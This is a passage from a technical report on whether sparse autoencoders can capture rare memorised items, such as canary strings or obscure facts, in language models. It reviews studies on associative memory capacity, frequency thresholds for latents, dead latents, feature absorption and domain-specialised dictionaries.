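| Michael Jordan | (0.48, 1.36) | 1.36 | −0.43 | −1.20 |
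| county judge | (1.44, −0.12) | −0.12 | 1.22 | −1.08 |
| canary string | (−1.44, −0.72) | −0.72 | −0.72 | 1.58 |

All three answers are right, even though the two-by-two matrix now holds three facts and three of its four entries each combine two of them. The keys also overlap, so the canary string changes Jordan's output from (0, 1) to (0.48, 1.36). This interference would be much smaller in a large model, because two random directions in a space with 12,288 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01.

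Even when the judge's key is present, no direction represents the fact that the judge was born in March. The activation going into the matrix W identifies the judge, and the one coming out represents "March", as it would for anyone born in that month. An autoencoder might find a latent for each, but the link between them is in W.

The two accounts of storage are more similar than they seem, because the toy network's W in the four-example square is also a sum of outer products, with the training examples as keys and the corners as values. Each example needs its own corner because the network has to reconstruct that specific example. But a model that only has to name one of three sports can return the same value for hundreds of athletes.

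### How many facts fit without a unit for each?

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) worked out how many pairs such a memory can hold. They gave every key and value a random direction in d dimensions and required different keys to have different values. They proved that a d-by-d matrix, built as above, can very probably return the right value for all N keys if d² is larger than N times some power of log N. For an MLP with m neurons, the same condition applies with md in place of d². When they trained small memories of both kinds, the number of pairs stored with at least 99% accuracy grew as predicted. No method can do much better, because storing N random choices among M answers takes at least N log M bits.

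The number of facts an MLP can store grows with its number of weights, not its number of neurons. In a model with 12,288 entries per vector and four times as many neurons in each MLP, storing one fact per neuron would limit a layer to about 49,000 facts. Garcia and colleagues proved that their hand-built MLP needs a number of weights proportional to F log F to store F facts. Ignoring constant factors, the same layer could then store tens of millions.

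Trained models also seem to store facts efficiently. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, cite several studies in which language models stored facts at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. A model that used a separate neuron for every fact could not match that rate as it grew. Dugan and colleagues also built a memory that needs 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the one Nichani and colleagues built. It turns each key into a short code and then expands the code into the value.

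The basic theorem shows that a network doesn't need a neuron for each fact, but it assumes that every key already has its own direction. Nichani and colleagues partly remove that assumption for facts that depend on both a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital". In their construction, attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP maps the sum straight to the answer. With 1,000 subjects and 50 relations, 1,050 input directions would be enough for 50,000 facts. Pythia's early MLPs similarly receive a rough sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. They could in principle map that sum to "basketball" without producing a direction for Michael Jordan.

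An experiment by Garcia and colleagues shows how completely a network can store facts in its weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on invented statements about books and their authors, with the facts stored in a separate MLP. They then changed up to 10% of the facts by swapping in another MLP, without changing the rest of the network. The swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of getting the new facts right, keeping the old ones and handling paraphrases, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. In a one-layer network, the activations entering the MLP don't depend on the MLP's weights. An autoencoder trained on those activations would therefore receive the same input before and after the swap, even though the model's answers had changed.

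A proof that a network can store a memory doesn't show that training will produce it. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that must pick out one informative token from a sequence and recall its label. For short sequences, three steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, achieved nearly the best possible capacity with nearly the minimum amount of data. Longer sequences needed either more data or a larger network, so compact storage may be harder to learn when a fact appears within a longer text.

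Keys may not stay arbitrary either. In the small graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied, wide networks had an associative memory after two training steps and took about 100 steps to arrange their vectors by distance in the graph. So when facts are connected, the vectors can come to hold some of the information that was at first only in the weights.

### From toy networks to language models

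The toy results show that a network can give a memorised item its own direction, but can also store a fact without one. They don't show which of these a given language model does, and Henighan and colleagues left open whether their account extends to real models at all.

The toy network processes a memorised example all at once, whereas a language model recites a string one character at a time. A canary string can be treated as a series of associations, in which each key is made from the characters so far and the value is the next character. Every hexadecimal string uses the same sixteen values, so a latent for "the next character is 7" would apply to all of them. The keys might be unrelated to one another, and then the string would have no single direction to find. Or each key might be the sum of a vector for the string and a vector for the position in it, much like a subject and a relation.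 An autoencoder could then find one direction for the whole string and another for each position. None of these toy experiments distinguishes between these two possibilities.

Findings about general features are easiest to extend to Michael Jordan, because his representation behaves like one. Extending them to the county judge is much harder. The model might give the judge a separate direction, group him with similar officials, or map the parts of his name directly to facts about him. In the last two cases, a dictionary with no latent for the judge would be accurate. Researchers would need separate evidence that the model has a direction for the judge before counting the missing latent as a failure of the autoencoder.

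## How common must a concept be before it gets a latent of its own?

An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so many of a model's directions, including any for memorised items, may not get one. The most detailed evidence on which concepts get a latent comes from Anthropic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model, and found that whether a concept got a latent depended closely on how often it came up in the training text.

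### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and reconstructed the residual stream halfway through the model. To look for a concept, the team gave Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely counted, but one that mentioned such physicists "such as" Feynman did not.

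Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The team concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found. However, the result is better evidence that the dictionary misses some of Sonnet's knowledge than that it misses features, since Sonnet may hold some of that knowledge only in its weights.

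The pattern was clearer for chemical elements. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had latents, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The team then ran a larger comparison of elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text like the autoencoders' training data. They used a plain text search, so the count for an element like lead included some sentences about leadership.

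In all four categories, the chance of finding a latent for a concept rose with the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve, and it passed 50% at a similar frequency in each. For each dictionary, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a large sample of text).

| Dictionary | Share of latents that were dead | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
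| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves roughly overlapped.

Sonnet and the autoencoders were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so anything rare in Sonnet's training data was also rare in the autoencoders'. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell whether an element lacked a latent because it rarely appeared in the autoencoder's training data or because Sonnet never learned a direction for it. Training autoencoders on specialised text is one way to separate these explanations.

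The matches also fall short of the strict definition of a dedicated latent, since the test did not check that each latent stayed silent on other subjects. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, makes this point about the paper's best-known latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's scoring rates the text at the latent's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The critique estimates from the plots that the label fits only the strongest activations, less than 10% of the total. On the other hand, the test could have missed a dedicated latent outside the five strongest.

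### Why frequency should matter

The training loss gives a simple reason to expect a threshold. A latent lowers the average loss by roughly

```
gain = p × (e − c)
```

where p is the share of tokens on which its feature is present, e is the squared error the latent removes each time, and c is the sparsity penalty for using it. With a fixed number of latents, the lowest loss comes from giving them to the features with the largest gains.

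Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through the simplest case, in which all features are at right angles and each is either absent or present at strength 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, and a feature with one adds only the penalty λ. Giving a latent to a feature that occurs with probability p therefore lowers the expected loss by p(1 − λ). Since features differ only in frequency, the best dictionary with N latents covers the N most common features.

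Real features probably differ in strength as well. A feature that is twice as strong contributes four times the squared error, so, ignoring the penalty, it could be four times as rare and still bring the same gain. These differences would turn a sharp cut-off into a gradual one, which may partly explain why Anthropic found an S-shaped curve. A threshold measured on vegetables and cities also might not hold for memorised strings. If a model represented a string unusually strongly, a latent for it would be worthwhile at a lower frequency.

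The argument so far doesn't explain why the threshold should be near one over the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that it may come from Zipf's law, a pattern in which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there are a billion concepts and that the nth most common one is present on one token in every n. If they are all equally strong and at right angles, and we ignore the penalty, the best dictionaries would look like this:

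| Live latents | Rarest concept with a latent | Share of concepts covered | Share of squared length rebuilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens | 0.1% | 68% |
| 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens | 0.3% | 72% |
| 12 million | once per 12 million tokens | 1.2% | 79% |
| 1 billion | once per billion tokens | 100% | 100% |

Zipf's law explains why the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of latents, but it doesn't explain the threshold's exact level. If the nth concept occurred on ten tokens in every n, the threshold would be ten times higher for every dictionary. The illustration matches Anthropic's level only because it uses a convenient constant.

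This describes the best possible dictionary, and training may not find it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features from a known list of 3,200. The autoencoders had an expansion factor of 32, which allows one latent per feature. When the features differed in frequency, every kind of autoencoder tested still captured only the most frequent ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a toolkit for tests of this kind, similarly describes very rare features as hard to learn and very frequent ones as dominating the loss.

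Better training can recover some of the rare features that sparse autoencoders miss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a test with 16,384 known features and the same number of latents. Standard techniques for reviving inactive latents helped even with rare features, and the paper's own training method recovered more features at every frequency. So at least part of the failure on rare features in these tests came from the training method rather than a shortage of latents.

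Artificial features leave out much of what makes language difficult. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against treating one such synthetic result as evidence about rare content in real language. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a small example from real activations, using labelled photographs of birds. None of the four pictures retrieved with the latent that best matched purple underparts showed any. The paper attributes this to the small number of such birds in the data.

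*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, shows mathematically that a standard sparse autoencoder generally shrinks or loses features unless the true features are extremely sparse, so rarity helps in this respect. But a latent for a one-off fact would hardly lower the loss, and training would have few chances to learn it.

### How large a dictionary would rare items need?

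Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had. They add that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise by a factor of about 7,000 if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

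Suppose, for illustration, that the training text has 10 trillion tokens and mentions the county judge 100 times, or once per 100 billion tokens. On Anthropic's pattern, a dictionary would need about 100 billion live latents to include one for the judge. A canary string with 1,000 copies occurs once per 10 billion tokens, but if the string is 30 tokens long and one latent could stay active throughout, that latent would be useful on about one token in 330 million. The gain formula depends on the number of tokens on which a latent is useful, so a long string with many copies might be easier to capture than an obscure name, although the dictionary would still need to be far larger than any of Anthropic's.

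Chris Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, reached a similar conclusion in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah suggested that models might also have many extremely sparse "memorization features". He thought it might be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency without a breakthrough.

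A reader of the online critique instead based a rough estimate on how much a model can store. A model with 70 billion parameters might hold 6 billion bits of memorised information, or 500 million features at 12 bits each. The reader doubted that autoencoders would work with features that rare. Both estimates assume that each piece of knowledge has its own direction, but facts stored as associations in the weights may not have one.

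Templeton and colleagues also stress that a concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction. A latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. A combination of latents could also specify the county judge, but is less likely to specify a random string, which has only its characters to distinguish it. The completeness study looked at single-word concepts and did not test either case.

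### A dead latent may only be a rare one

The number of latents counted as live depends on how many tokens researchers sample. Anthropic classed a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that worked perfectly but fired on only one token in a billion would have about a 99% chance of being classed as dead, assuming its firings are independent. Even a latent that fired once per 12 million tokens, the threshold for the largest dictionary, would be classed as dead about 43% of the time. The chance is higher still for latents that represent real names, since names tend to appear several times in one document and then not at all for a long stretch.

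Some of the roughly 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary could therefore detect rare items. If so, the count of 12 million live latents, on which the extrapolation to a billion is based, is too low. The two smaller dictionaries are less vulnerable to this problem because their thresholds are well above one in 10 million.

Most dead latents probably have other causes, though. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), enlarging a dictionary for the language model Qwen3-8B from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%. An autoencoder of the smaller size had only 28.2% dead latents when it scored directions by their angle to the activation and ignored the activation's length. Concepts were just as common in the text, so rarity can't explain the difference.

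The part of the model that the autoencoder reconstructs also matters. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compares dictionaries of 65,536 latents at the same layer. About 94% of the latents were dead when the autoencoder reconstructed attention outputs, compared with 17% for the residual stream. The paper links this to attention outputs being concentrated in fewer dimensions, which leaves many latents pointing in directions where there is little to reconstruct.

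A longer sample would help to distinguish a rare latent from a useless one, but only up to a point. Michaud and colleagues mention latents that did not fire in more than 250 million tokens, but a latent that fires on average once in a billion tokens would have a 78% chance of not firing in a sample of 250 million. It would be more efficient to run the autoencoder on passages chosen to contain particular rare names or strings and see whether any supposedly dead latents fire.

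### Why average scores hide the missing facts

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by averaging its errors over ordinary text. The reconstructions from Anthropic's three dictionaries kept at least 65% of the variation between Sonnet's activations, a measure called variance explained. If a dictionary completely fails to rebuild an activation of typical size that occurs once in a billion tokens, its variance explained falls by about 0.0000001 percentage points. A million separate failures of this kind would lower it by about 0.1 points in total.

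Scores based on the model's predictions have the same weakness. A model that has memorised a 32-digit hexadecimal string can predict each digit with near certainty. If the reconstruction destroys that memory, the model has to guess at random among the sixteen possible digits, and its loss rises by 4 bits per digit, or 128 bits for the string. But if the string occurs once in a billion tokens, the average loss rises by only about 0.0000001 bits per token, which is far too little to notice.

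A rare item is unlikely to appear in the evaluation data. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) calculated the main scores for *Gemma Scope 2*, a large set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about 2.1 million tokens, so an item that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 0.2% chance of appearing. They used 50,000 sequences to measure how often latents fire, which raises the chance to about 5%.

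Even fairly common concepts can be too rare for random sampling. To measure how reliably the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to text about the bridge, Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude search for such text in 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total. Anthropic reported that the snippets did not contain enough examples. A rarer item, such as a particular county judge or an uncommon identifier, would need a test built around it.

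The Zipf illustration shows the same problem for a whole dictionary. With 12 million latents for a billion concepts, the reconstruction keeps 79% of the squared length, but almost 99% of the concepts have no latent. A researcher who saw only the 79% could easily think the dictionary was nearly complete.

### Common features can take more than one latent

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary divide up concepts that a smaller one already covers, which is called feature splitting. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Some of these finer latents may be useful, but the largest dictionary still had no latent for about four in ten London boroughs. The larger dictionaries also added some new concepts, such as a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

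Michaud and colleagues examine a case in which this could go badly wrong. Some features may be continuous, like a position in the week, where midnight on Tuesday would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. The possible values form a curve or surface, called a manifold. When the team trained autoencoders on points around a circle, the latents divided the circle into arcs. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. Dozens of latents could fit on one circle before the loss stopped falling.

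A common manifold can then compete with rare features for every additional latent. To model this, Michaud and colleagues let the frequency of feature i fall as i^−(1+α) and the loss on a feature with n latents fall as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

```
features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))
```

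With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

They also simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, the dictionary found just 3 million features. A rough check with β = 0.05 shows how this happens. Measured in units of the commonest feature's frequency, the gains from one more latent are

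```
on the manifold, after 97 million latents:  0.05 × (97 million)^−1.05 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰
on the three-millionth feature:             (3 million)^−1.5         ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰
```

The manifold occurs so often that tiny improvements in representing it reduce the autoencoder's loss as much as a first latent for a rare feature. A latent for a one-off fact would reduce the loss even less.

It is still unclear whether this happens in language models, and Michaud and colleagues give some evidence against it. Real features seem to vary in strength as well as position. When they added such variation to their artificial data, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They also searched Google's earlier Gemma Scope dictionaries for large groups of nearly parallel latents, which would be a sign of heavy tiling, and found few.

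Anthropic's measured threshold does not settle this either, because it is compatible both with a dictionary in which nearly every latent represents a new feature and with one in which most latents are wasted. In the harmful case, the model's formulas imply that the threshold frequency falls as N^−(1+β). With β = 0.05, going from 1 million to 12 million live latents would lower the threshold by a factor of about 13, compared with about 11 under Zipf's law with no tiling. The three curves would overlap fairly well in either case.

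Feature absorption is another way for common material to use up latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. One dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B had a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" contained part of the "starts with S" direction instead. When the team removed that part, ablating the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

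The sparsity penalty explains why. Every instance of "short" also starts with S, so one latent that adds both directions gives the same reconstruction as two separate latents, at a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not prevent it.

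Savings of this kind can make a latent for a common combination more valuable than one for a rare feature. Suppose a pair of features occurs once in 10,000 tokens and a combined latent reduces the penalty by 0.1 each time, for an average gain of 0.00001 per token. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, and removes an error of 1 each time, has an average gain of at most 0.000001 per token. The combined latent's gain is at least ten times larger, even though it adds no information.

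Absorption also makes it harder to identify a concept from several latents. If the latent for "Michael Jordan" has absorbed the basketball direction, the general basketball latent may not activate on his name. Someone who looks only at which latents are active could then conclude that the model does not connect Jordan with basketball. Running the model on the reconstruction avoids this mistake, because the decoder still adds the basketball direction through Jordan's latent.

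### Have newer dictionaries changed the picture?

Most of the newer public dictionaries are smaller than Anthropic's largest. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set for Llama 3.1 8B, has at most 128,000 latents per dictionary. McDougall and colleagues go up to about 1 million, but only for the residual stream at four depths in each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, provides dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents for seven models.

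If Anthropic's pattern holds for these models, a dictionary with a million live latents should usually include concepts that occur at least once per million tokens. For one with 128,000, the threshold would be about once per 128,000 tokens. By this measure, both sets would miss many concepts that the largest Claude dictionary captured. But they use different models and kinds of autoencoder, and neither the evaluation in *Gemma Scope 2* nor the training account in *Qwen-Scope* includes a comparable test of concept frequency. The evidence for the threshold therefore still comes from three dictionaries for one model.

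The newer sets show progress on the problems that make the competition worse. The Qwen Team added a training loss to keep latents active, and almost all of their dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google used a Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. Earlier work had found that this loss reduces absorption. These changes could free latents for rarer features, but frequent features still have the same basic advantage.

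McDougall and colleagues also found that latents that fire less often tend to be slightly easier to interpret, so rare latents are not necessarily noise. They list how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice, among the open problems.

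## Can training on rare material help, and would the new latents describe the model or the data?

The simplest way to get a latent for something rare is to make it common in the text the autoencoder trains on, which takes much less compute than adding billions of latents. Several teams have done this for whole subjects, such as physics and medicine, with fairly good results. A single memorised string poses a further problem, because an autoencoder trained on the string often enough may learn it from the text, even if the language model has no feature for it.

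### Specialised sparse autoencoders

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) take an autoencoder already trained on general text and continue training it on text about a particular subject. To find that text, they search a large general corpus for material related to a small sample. For physics, the sample was about 9,200 tokens from scientific papers, and the search returned 13.9 million tokens of web pages.

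They compared three ways of searching:

- BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the sample and gives rare words more weight.
- Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each document into a vector, and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the sample's.
- TracIn works out how the autoencoder's weights would change in response to a document, and favours documents that would push the weights the same way as the sample. The team used it only to re-rank the top 1% of documents from one of the other searches.

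Muhamed and colleagues tested the autoencoders by running the language model Gemma 2B on their reconstructions and measuring how well it predicted physics text. They compared autoencoders with the same number of active latents. The TracIn versions did best, followed closely by dense retrieval and then BM25. Further training on general text did worst. BM25 did much worse on physics questions and answers than on papers. Training on the original sample several times improved the results on papers but worsened them on questions and answers. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had overfitted to the format of the sample.

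They also checked whether the dictionary covered rarer vocabulary. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens that its direction most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens than the dictionary given further general training. This is evidence only about rare words, because a dictionary could cover every word in a judge's biography without having a latent for the judge.

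Training on physics text still favours the most common physics. Muhamed and colleagues therefore changed the way the loss combines the N activations in a training batch. If L_i is the ordinary loss on activation i, the new loss is

```
tilted loss = (1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t L_i) )
```

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss in the batch. Suppose 999 activations each have a loss of 1 and a badly reconstructed one has a loss of 5. Under the ordinary average, the badly reconstructed one gets 0.1% of the weight when the autoencoder updates. It gets about 5% at t = 1 and about 75% at t = 2.

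In a small test with only 64 latents and t set to one billion, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. On physics text, stronger tilting covered more rare tokens, but the latents also tended to fire more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe the result as better for detecting rare concepts and worse for controlling them precisely, which is a mixed result for anyone who wants a latent for one person. Tilting also favours whatever the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which could be noise, and it can only reweight what is in the batch. With the team's batches of 4,096 tokens, an item that occurs on one token in a billion would appear in about one batch in 244,000, so researchers would still have to search for related text first.

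The largest measured improvement comes from a different task. Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. They ablated the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general autoencoders, and to 88.5% with autoencoders specialised on text retrieved using only five biographies. Most of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after the ablation (89.0% against 89.5%). The result shows that specialised latents can affect behaviour, but it is weak evidence about one-off facts because gender is a very common feature.

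### What followed in 2025 and 2026

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The autoencoders explained 15–20% more variance than Google's general Gemma Scope autoencoders, and had latents for things like infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text had no latents for refusal (a chat model declining certain requests), while those trained on chats did. An autoencoder can therefore miss something the model clearly does because the autoencoder's own training text rarely shows it.

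Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a small second autoencoder on the general autoencoder's reconstruction error, without changing the general one. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. In the basketball example from the start of this report, the first autoencoder's error was (0, 0.08, −0.06), which points exactly along the direction for the missing player, so a second autoencoder would have had nothing else to learn from that activation.

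Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents for each subject and trained them on a billion tokens. The table shows the share of variance explained for the model Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Test text | General autoencoder | With the second autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

Performance on general text barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on the UN debates, at 0.850, but its score on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515.

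Another option is to select training activations for variety rather than by subject. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation furthest from those already chosen. This method gave latents that were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. It also favoured unusually long activation vectors, so it might help with a memorised string only if the model represents that string strongly.

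All of these experiments concern broad subjects or general text. None of them tried to recover one obscure person or one identifier.

### How an autoencoder could memorise a string

The more often a string appears in the autoencoder's training data, the more the autoencoder can lower its loss by giving the string a latent, whether or not the language model has memorised it. A language model that was never trained on the string still produces similar activations each time it reads the string in similar surroundings. If those activations appear thousands of times, the autoencoder can learn a latent for them.

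A sparse autoencoder trained on a rare string could learn a latent that seems specific to it by merging ordinary features. Suppose that at one point in the string the model represents four features: the current character is 7, the text is hexadecimal, this is the seventeenth character, and the file is a benchmark. Each has strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Four separate latents would have a total activation of 4. One latent pointing along the sum of the four directions would give the same reconstruction with an activation of only 2, which halves the sparsity penalty. If only three of the features are present, this latent's activation before thresholding falls to 1.5, so a threshold between 1.5 and 2 would keep it inactive almost everywhere else. It would look like a dedicated latent for the string, or for one point in it, although the model has no feature for either.

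Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, call such blends "molecules" and point out that no dictionary could separate two features that always occur together. Exact copies of a string create this problem because the model represents the same things at a given character in every copy.

### Do existing latents reflect the text?

Many latents do respond to common sequences of tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran GPT-2 small on individual tokens without context and recorded which latents fired in a popular set of public dictionaries. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others.

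The proposed remedy is a table with one vector per token. The decoder adds the current token's vector to its output, so the latents no longer need to reconstruct the token. The modified autoencoders matched the usual reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token. In a blind comparison, the average complexity score for TopK autoencoders rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5, though the sample was very small, at 20 latents from each dictionary.

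A token latent can still describe the model, since a language model has to keep track of the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm found that activations deep in several models remained very similar to the activations for the last token alone. Their result mostly shows which of the model's features a dictionary uses its latents for. It still gives reason for caution with memorised strings, because a canary string is a long sequence of tokens, and enough copies would make that sequence common. The table of single tokens would not remove that sequence.

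A stricter test uses a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors and others had random ones. In another control, the trained model received fresh random noise at every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

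Another language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge which highlighted tokens would activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. So latents can be easy to explain as long as each token has a consistent vector, even if that vector and all the later processing are random. A random model would also process a repeated string the same way each time, so an autoencoder trained on that model could presumably learn a latent for the string.

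The scores missed some differences. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those from random models mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models, and they mention two contrary results. Bricken and colleagues' explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own results, small random models scored relatively poorly, but the gap with trained models closed as the models grew.

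### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the test by keeping the trained language model and making parts of the autoencoder random. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. One baseline fixed each latent's direction at random, and another fixed random encoder weights, which determine which texts activate each latent. A softer version of the first let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles).

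The headline scores were close:

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the softer baseline still leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did much worse on some measures. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the softer baseline and 85% for a fully trained autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on editing. Even so, with random encoder weights, about 30% of the latents had explanations that were more than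 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

A large dictionary can thus produce readable latents for broad concepts partly by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a latent that fires on one particular string, because the closest of 73,728 random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given target. If such a latent appears after extra training on the string, the more likely problem is that the autoencoder learned the string from its own training data, so the latent doesn't reflect what the model stores.

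The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Learned directions can also do far better than random ones. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), 479 latents passed a strict test of how fully they covered a broad category of images, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. This baseline was easier to beat because the random vectors had no trained parts.

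Peng and colleagues offer a more general defence. They assume that a model's activations are sparse sums of real features, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary recovers the features most common in its training text. On this theory, training on different text should give different latents, which can still match real features. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. Between pairs of autoencoders trained on different datasets, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

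Their guarantee applies to a feature only if its frequency exceeds some constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features left out of the dictionary. A one-off fact would be far too rare in ordinary text, but extra copies could make it common enough. The theory therefore gives some support to specialised training, if the model has a feature for the item. It can't establish that the model has one, because it assumes that such features exist.

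### Controls for a memorised string

Suppose that extra training produces a latent that fires only on one canary string. Four checks would help to show what it represents.

| Check | If the latent reflects the model's memory | If it only reflects the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a made-up string the same number of copies | The made-up string gets no comparable latent | It gets an equally selective latent |
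| Use the same recipe on a model that never saw the real string | The latent is missing or much weaker | The latent is just as selective |
| Ablate the latent and test recall | The model can no longer continue the string | Recall survives, or other abilities fail too |
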